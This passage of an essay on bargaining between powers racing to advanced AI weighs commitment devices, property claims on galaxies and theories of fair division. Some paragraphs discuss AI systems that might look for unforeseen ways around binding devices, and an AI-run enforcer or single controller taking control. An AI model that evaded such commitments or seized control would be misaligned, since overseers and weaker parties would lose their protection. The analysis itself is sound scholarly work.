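One remedy is for the two powers to grow at the same rate, so that neither gets far enough ahead to stop the other from retaliating. Forethought compares this to the arms control treaties of the Cold War, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable. The mutual sabotage of AI projects described earlier would serve a similar purpose. A power that was pulling ahead could also give its rival some of its new strength. European states once did this with territory, and a power today might share chips or AI models.

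The threat of retaliation can deter cheating only if no single act of cheating is decisive. Suppose cooperation gives each side 50 units a year, and each values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. Cooperating for ever is then worth 500. A side that cheats might get 60 units this year and 40 a year after the other retaliates, which is worth 420, so it does better to cooperate. But if cheating gives it all 100 units every year from now on, cheating is worth 1,000. Greater patience makes this kind of cheating more tempting, because the prize lasts for ever. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim cannot retaliate. A country might also be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

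A second approach is to make a deal for a limited period, perhaps covering only resources that will be useful in the next 20 years, and renegotiate near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But the new terms will reflect the balance of power at that time. If by then A had a 99% chance of winning, B could expect about 1.5% of the resources in the Nash solution, however equal the first deal was. Both sides might therefore spend the last years of the agreement racing to improve their positions, and the deal could collapse before it expired.

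AI systems could help each side bind itself. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure that it would retaliate after a nuclear attack. Forethought suggests a more refined version that would respond to small violations in proportion, or damage a country's own assets if its government broke the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others, and Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave. As with threats, it is hard to prove that the commitment is real. B would also have to know that A had no second system without the restriction. If the party to be bound is an AI, the device must keep working even if the AI becomes smart enough to look for ways around it that people did not foresee. Mohseni argues that people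 should build such devices while they can still halt the AI's development, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater power.

The most ambitious remedy is an enforcer that both powers build together, such as an impartial AI-run military strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks that an AI-run force could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, since both sides would design it. The two powers could also merge some functions, as European Union members did with trade and currency, so that neither could manage alone. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that major powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. But an enforcer that could overpower both sides would itself be in control. As Mohseni puts it, binding institutions move the question of alignment to the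 enforcer, so everyone would depend on whether its goals included upholding the agreement.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. A deal can be worth making even if it might fail. In the original example, the race is worth 2 to each side and the equal deal is worth 3.7. If a failed deal merely sends both sides back to the race, any chance of success makes it worth trying. If instead a party that keeps its word gets only 1 when the other cheats, the deal must have at least a 37% chance of holding, since (2 − 1) / (3.7 − 1) ≈ 0.37. Good enforcement therefore includes ensuring that a betrayed party can still defend itself.

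### Property claims on galaxies

Ownership depends on a similar promise that whoever is in control later will respect what people own now. Some investors and writers expect shares in AI companies to become claims on moons, stars or galaxies. *Dos Capital* calls it unwise to assume that private property will survive superintelligence indefinitely. It quotes Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing a declaration of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and points out that property has not been robust to changes of this size in the past.

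It might survive for several reasons. AI systems could follow rules requiring them to obey the law, and the people in charge would probably be rich and want to keep what they had. There might be no time to design another system. Even a small group that seized control could use its members' shareholdings as a ready-made formula for dividing the gains. But survival would require a lot to go right, and the last case would help only shareholders who belonged to the group. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes outcomes in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and abundance for all.

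In the 100-unit example, a legal title to 5 units gives G a fallback of 5 only if someone would defend the title after G refused an offer. If C can ignore it, G's fallback is zero. A title could still be useful earlier, while other parties have the power to act on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if international law clearly banned exclusive grabs of space resources, other countries would be more likely to stop one while they still could. It predicts major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

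If property survives, the way governments distribute space will affect which early deals are possible. If they auction it, as the United States auctions parts of the radio spectrum, money would buy stars, and two people could bet on the future by putting money into escrow today. If governments instead gave every citizen an equal certificate for some number of stars, today's money might be worth little in comparison. People would then have to pledge certificates they did not yet own, and most courts in common-law countries would not enforce such a promise. If nobody could own or trade space, people could still agree to support each other's political aims. Americans can legally swap votes, for example, though they cannot sell them.

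### The case for waiting

People who sign early may not understand what they are giving up. Someone who is content with a comfortable life might sell a claim to a million stars for a better house, and later think of many things to do with the stars. Someone who misjudges the value of what they stake has made a bad deal whatever the result, unlike someone who knowingly takes a risk and loses. Such mistakes would be especially hard to repair if AI did all the work, because people could not earn back what they had lost.

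Russia in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent. Its government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Claims on space would be even harder to value, and the wealthy and well connected would probably understand them first.

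Forethought suggests that governments could require people to pass a test of understanding, let courts cancel deals that were clearly foolish when the parties made them, or stop people from staking more than, say, 10% of their future claims. But a cap would also prevent cautious people from buying much insurance, and no court could impose one on two great powers.

A deal between great powers also affects those outside it. If A and B divide all 10,000 units equally, nothing is left for anyone else, and a third country with a 5% chance of winning the race would lose that chance. A and B could instead set aside 2,000 units for everyone else and keep 4,000 each. Their own payoffs would fall only from about 3.7 to 3.6, still far above the 2 they expect from racing. But nothing would force A and B to share unless the others had leverage.

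*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that humanity should end the period of acute danger from AI before it makes any lasting decisions about the future. That would allow more time to think, but if the period ends with one party in control, it will be too late to make deals based on uncertainty about who will win. A partial solution is to limit early deals to who owns what, as Forethought suggests, and decide later how to use it. A and B could then agree on their shares while each still feared losing, without knowing what they would want to do with a galaxy.

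## Whether a division based on threats is fair, and what could replace it

When two powers made a deal before a race, the favourite got the larger share because it could expect more from racing. Bargaining theory explains why the stronger party gets more, but that doesn't mean that party should. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, when one of them first used bargaining theory to recommend a division rather than predict one.

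### The pianist and the trumpeter

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, set out to arbitrate between two neighbours who disturb each other. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each would most like to play alone. Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their payoffs on scales from 0 to 1.

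| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they can't agree, both play. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew has less to fear from a breakdown. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should have 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets.

Other formulas favour Matthew too. If he plays on a fraction t of the evenings and Luke plays on the rest, Luke's average payoff is 1 − t/2 and Matthew's is 2/9 + 7t/9. Nash's rule then maximizes

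(1 − t/2) × (1/9 + 7t/9),

which gives t = 13/14, or about 40 evenings in every 43. The philosopher David Gauthier prefers a formula that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Under that formula, Matthew gets about 27. No formula has every property that people might want in a fair procedure, so choosing one already involves a moral judgement.

The division also depends on the fallback. If a landlord silenced both men whenever they disagreed, Luke's fallback would be worth 1/6 and Matthew's would be worth 0. Nash's rule would then give Matthew 30 evenings instead of 40, and Gauthier's formula would give him 24 instead of 27.

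Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, thought that Braithwaite's whole approach was mistaken, because "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". In Rawls's version of the example, Matthew plays the drums, Luke plays the violin, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays at the same time. Matthew loses nothing if the talks fail, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to drum as often as he likes. A controller whom nobody can hurt, and who needs nothing from anyone, is in Matthew's position.

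In Rawls's own account, people first agree on principles for judging one another's complaints. They know these principles will bind them later, in circumstances they can't foresee, so nobody can tailor a principle to his own case. Each chooses as if an enemy were going to assign him his place. Rawls thinks they would start from equality and allow only inequalities that benefit everyone. They would hardly agree to favour whoever has least to fear from a breakdown, since any of them might turn out to be Luke. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later version of the argument, in which Rawls says a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history.

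The need for agreement can't by itself justify giving Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. A defender of Braithwaite could reply that an arbitrator has to propose something both men will accept, but an equal division could also meet that requirement. It would give Luke 0.75 and Matthew 0.61, compared with 0 and 0.11 if both play, so Matthew would be far better off accepting it than having no deal.

Rawls's argument also has a difficulty, because it assumes that the parties are equal enough in power that none of them can normally dominate the others, which is false once there is a controller. But he says that the standard of fairness still applies where people have no choice about taking part, as in slavery, because they can always ask which principles they would accept if they were similarly placed. A division that a controller imposes can therefore be unfair by his principles, but those principles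 give a controller who doesn't care about fairness no reason to change it. Rawls accepts that game theory may correctly describe how amoral egoists behave.

### Starting from what people could seize

The economist James Buchanan (1975) wanted a theory that would also apply to egoists. In *The Limits of Liberty*, he tried to explain how law could arise among unequal, self-interested people, starting "from where we are" rather than from an imaginary world of equals.

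Suppose two people share an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, stealing the other's and guarding his own, until neither can gain by changing the mix. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Since theft and defence waste effort, both gain if they agree to disarm. In Buchanan's example, their payoffs rise from 9 and 2 to 19 and 7. Property rights begin with this agreement, and ordinary trade comes later.

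The rights are likely to be unequal because the natural distribution behind them is unequal. Buchanan accepts that if one person is strong enough, the agreement may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they otherwise could. He uses this to explain how rights arise and does not claim that it makes them just.

The advantage of Buchanan's starting point is that nobody has to accept less than they could get by refusing. It can also help the poorer party, because someone who lives better by stealing than by working will respect property only if the richer party first hands some over. But it gives people a reason to arm before they bargain, since whoever could seize more will get a better deal.

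The agreement may also be fragile. In Buchanan's example, each party would gain by cheating while the other kept its word, one by 3 and the other by 4. Fear of falling back to payoffs of 9 and 2 can keep two people to their agreement, but a party whose strength keeps growing has less and less to fear from a return to force.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejects both this starting point and that of the economist John Harsanyi, who began from the outcome in which both sides carry out their threats. For Gauthier, a fair bargain can begin only after removing every gain that one party made by worsening another's position. He calls this condition the proviso, after a limit that John Locke placed on acquiring property. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes the full version, which allows people to worsen someone else's position to avoid worsening their own. Gauthier judges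 whether C has made G worse off by asking how G would have fared in C's absence. Failing to help someone therefore doesn't count as harming them.

Gauthier defends the proviso by arguing that people gain from cooperating only if most of them keep their agreements willingly, because constant policing takes a lot of resources. Someone robbed of the products of his labour may have to take whatever deal the thief then offers. Gauthier writes, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Anyone who wants willing partners must therefore give up the proceeds of force before the bargaining starts. Without the proviso, he argues, cooperation tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, historical privilege or unequal technology.

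In the 100-unit example, the proviso would stop C from demanding payment for not wrecking G's 5 units, and G from demanding payment for not sabotaging C. But it gives G little protection when they divide unclaimed galaxies. If G did not exist, C could have all 100 units, so by taking 95, C only limits what it loses through G's existence, which the exception seems to allow. Gauthier also requires private ownership to leave others at least as well off as when everyone could use the land. That would protect a farmer who used to graze sheep on a common, but a group that could never have reached a galaxy loses nothing when C claims it.

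The compliance argument also works only if C needs willing partners. If machines do C's work and guard its property, G's resentment does C almost no harm. Gauthier holds that it is rational to accept the proviso only towards people one expects to benefit from cooperating with, so the argument weakens as the imbalance of power grows.

Lehning objects that Gauthier's bargainers never agree to their starting point. They arrive with rights to their own talents and to what they produce by their labour, and bargain only over what cooperation adds. Lehning suggests that they should first agree on those rights. Rawls differs from Gauthier more sharply. He sees no sense in asking what each person would have produced outside society, and he applies his principles to everything society produces. In the 100-unit example, Gauthier's method would divide the surplus over some fallback, while Rawls's would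 divide all 100 units.

### People with nothing to contribute

Buchanan and Gauthier both treat justice as a system of rules that people follow for mutual advantage. Critics object that such a system owes nothing to anyone who cannot add to the gains. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls this the Vulnerability Objection. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, reports that Vanderschraaf uses the objection to argue that many theories of this kind, including David Hume's, are not proper accounts of justice because they deny its benefits to people who cannot contribute.

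Vanderschraaf replies with a repeated game in which some players can provide help and others need it. He shows that self-interested players can sustain a practice of helping the vulnerable. The basic idea is that players who can contribute may refuse to cooperate with anyone who neglects those who can't.

Suppose that each able person gains 3 a year from cooperating with the others, and that helping the vulnerable costs 1 of this. Someone who refuses to help saves 1 this year but loses the remaining 2 in every later year. If next year's payoff counts for 90% of this year's, the loss is worth

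2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

So even an egoist does better to help.

This answers the claim that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable, but it doesn't show that mutual advantage always will. The same people could just as well settle on helping only one another. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that Vanderschraaf has answered that claim, but concedes that his approach cannot guarantee protection.

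The reply also depends on the helpers' need for one another. The loss of 18 in the calculation is the value of future cooperation. A controller that needs nobody would lose nothing by refusing, and would save 1 a year. Vanderschraaf's mechanism could still work among several powers that trade with one another. If A and B each refused to trade with anyone who took the last units from G, G could keep those units without having any leverage of its own.

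### Six rules for the no-deal outcome

If the parties' strength should not decide the division, they need another rule for what happens without a deal. The next table applies six candidate rules to the 100-unit example, assuming linear values. Each pair lists C's units first.

| Rule for the no-deal outcome | No deal | Deal, equal bargaining power | Deal, C makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
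| What each could get by force, with threats | 62, 0 | 81, 19 | 100, 0 |
| What each had before advanced AI | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 100, 0 |
| What each would have without threats | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| Equal split | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Even lottery (average) | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Fixed by law at 40 each | 40, 40 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |

The first row comes from the earlier case in which both sides threatened each other. The rule rewards threats directly and favours whichever side can do a lot of damage with little harm to itself, which is usually the stronger side. It also requires each side to know how much the other could destroy. Both have a reason to exaggerate this, and they could only find out for certain by fighting.

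The second rule can mean several things, because nobody held any galaxies before advanced AI. In the table, it means that neither side may use AI to settle space after a breakdown. Both then have almost none of the 100 units, so they bargain over everything and split it equally if their bargaining power is equal. If C makes the final offer, G gets no galaxies but keeps its old life on Earth.

If the rule instead protected G's old standard of living but left C free to expand, C would have nearly all 100 units even without a deal. Mohseni uses this old standard of living as the baseline but does not claim that it is the right one, and notes that a standard of fair division could lead to different verdicts. A third version would preserve each group's share of the world's wealth, so G would get 40 units if it owned 40% of that wealth. This would favour people who were already rich.

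Once the relevant date has passed, no new threat can change what people had then. But the rule lets people keep what they gained from older threats, and if they know the date in advance, they will rush to take things before it. Records of wealth provide most of the information needed for the third version. Comparing standards of living is harder, especially if people now want things that did not exist before.

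Under the third rule, the parties leave each other alone. The example doesn't specify what each would then hold, so the table assumes that C has faster probes and would settle 90 units. With nothing wasted, there is no surplus to bargain over. G gets only 10 units, fewer than the 19 it could get when both sides made threats, because its sabotage no longer counts. G would do better under a ban on threats than under mutual threats only if it could peacefully settle more than 19 units. A ban would also help G if it were vulnerable to extortion, since G ended up with a single unit when C threatened to create suffering that G cared about.

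This rule removes the reward for threats if everyone can recognize a threat. A strike and an act of sabotage may harm a controller equally, but the strikers only withhold their own labor. In other cases, the parties would disagree about what belonged to whom. The rule also requires them to estimate what would have happened if they had left each other alone, and each could choose the estimate that suited it.

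An equal split is much simpler, because nobody has to measure military strength or compare the parties' wellbeing. G gains most from it, and threats don't affect the shares. But the parties must agree on who counts as a party. If G divided itself into two groups, the three groups would get a third each, and G's total would rise from 50 to about 67 units. Dividing per person would prevent this among humans, but if AI systems counted too, C might claim more by making billions of copies of them.

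Simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggest one reason equal division appeals to people. Pairs of players divide a good, and each player has a fixed claim of a third, a half or two thirds of it. If the two claims add up to more than the whole, both players get nothing. Strategies that do well become more common. From most starting mixtures, everybody ends up claiming half, because players who claim two thirds can make a deal only with those who claim a third. The result applies poorly to C and G, because a failed deal in Skyrms's game leaves both sides with nothing, whereas C would still have 75 units in the original example.

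A lottery over who decides gives each side the same average share as an equal split, but one side ends up with everything. Binmore (2007) compares Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own position in society, to a lottery of this kind. As in the race between two powers, a party with diminishing returns would gain from a deal before the draw. If G's payoff is the square root of its units, an even chance of getting 100 units is worth the same to it as 25 units for certain. If C's payoff is linear in its units and the two have equal bargaining power, Nash's rule would give G about 37 units and C about 63.

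The lottery therefore favours parties willing to gamble. It removes the influence of threats only if nobody can use them to change the odds or overturn the result. Weighting each side's chance by its military strength would bring back the first rule, while weighting it by population would favour G. The organizers need no information beyond the weights, but everyone must trust the draw and the loser must not resist the result.

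A law can fix the no-deal outcome at any level. In the table, it gives each side 40 units and holds back 20 until they agree. Even if C makes the final offer, it must offer G at least 40. Threats don't affect the division as long as the law also protects those 40 units from attack. The parties need to know little beyond what the law says, but they have a strong reason to influence the lawmakers. If C wrote the law, it could give G nothing. The lawmakers would also have to decide whether to include people with no leverage, such as future generations. This discretion makes the rule the most flexible of the six and the easiest to misuse.

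Mohseni describes a similar hope held by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it matters more that everyone accepts the same laws than that AI systems share human values. People could then live on income from what they own, even if they could no longer do useful work.

### Who would enforce the rule

A practical objection to any rule that gives C less than it could take is that C might ignore it. With equal bargaining power and the original fallbacks, C could expect 85 units. An equal split would give it 50, so C would gain 35 by ignoring the rule. It will comply only if it would lose more than that by breaking the rule, or if it cares about fairness. In the earlier example, G's sabotage could destroy only 10 units.

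A third party, E, that could impose a loss of more than 35 units on C could enforce the equal split. But like the joint enforcer that two powers might build, E would then be in control. Whether it protected G or accepted a large payment from C not to would depend on its values. Adding another enforcer to watch E raises the same problem. A machine that enforces the rule automatically would have to follow instructions that somebody chose and nobody could later change.

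In ordinary politics, Buchanan's contracts need a state to enforce them, and that state must also limit its own behaviour. He admits that nobody can prove a constitution will restrain a government. But people make a government's decisions, and if they believe in its constitutional limits, they may act as though those limits were real. A controller with automated forces would not face this check unless its systems could refuse unlawful orders.

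The best reply to the objection is that the parties can enforce rules on one another while power is still spread out, and those rules can affect who later becomes strong enough to enforce anything. Suppose ten parties are roughly equal in strength, and each could impose a loss of 5 units on a party that tried to seize control. Together, nine of them could impose a loss of 45, which is more than the 35 units at stake. If they wait until one party is far ahead and each of the others can impose a loss of only 1, their combined threat falls to 9, which is too small to deter it.

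Early rules would therefore do the most good if they covered control of computing power and automated force as well as the division of galaxies. For example, they could limit how much of either one party may command, or require several independent bodies to approve any use of force. An enforcer under divided control could still behave badly, but no single party with bad values could direct it. Simple rules would also help, because ten parties can act together against a violation only if they all recognize it.

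The reply has limits, because each of the ten would prefer to leave it to the others to confront a rule-breaker. The party most likely to win may also refuse to sign, or may build its lead in secret. A willingness to punish is not enough to make the rules fair, either. The biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd found that punishment can stabilize almost any norm once enough people are ready to enforce it. Ten powers could use the same methods to guarantee everyone else a share of space or to keep them out of it. Spreading power among the ten would prevent a single controller from choosing the division, but people outside the group would still depend on what its members wanted.
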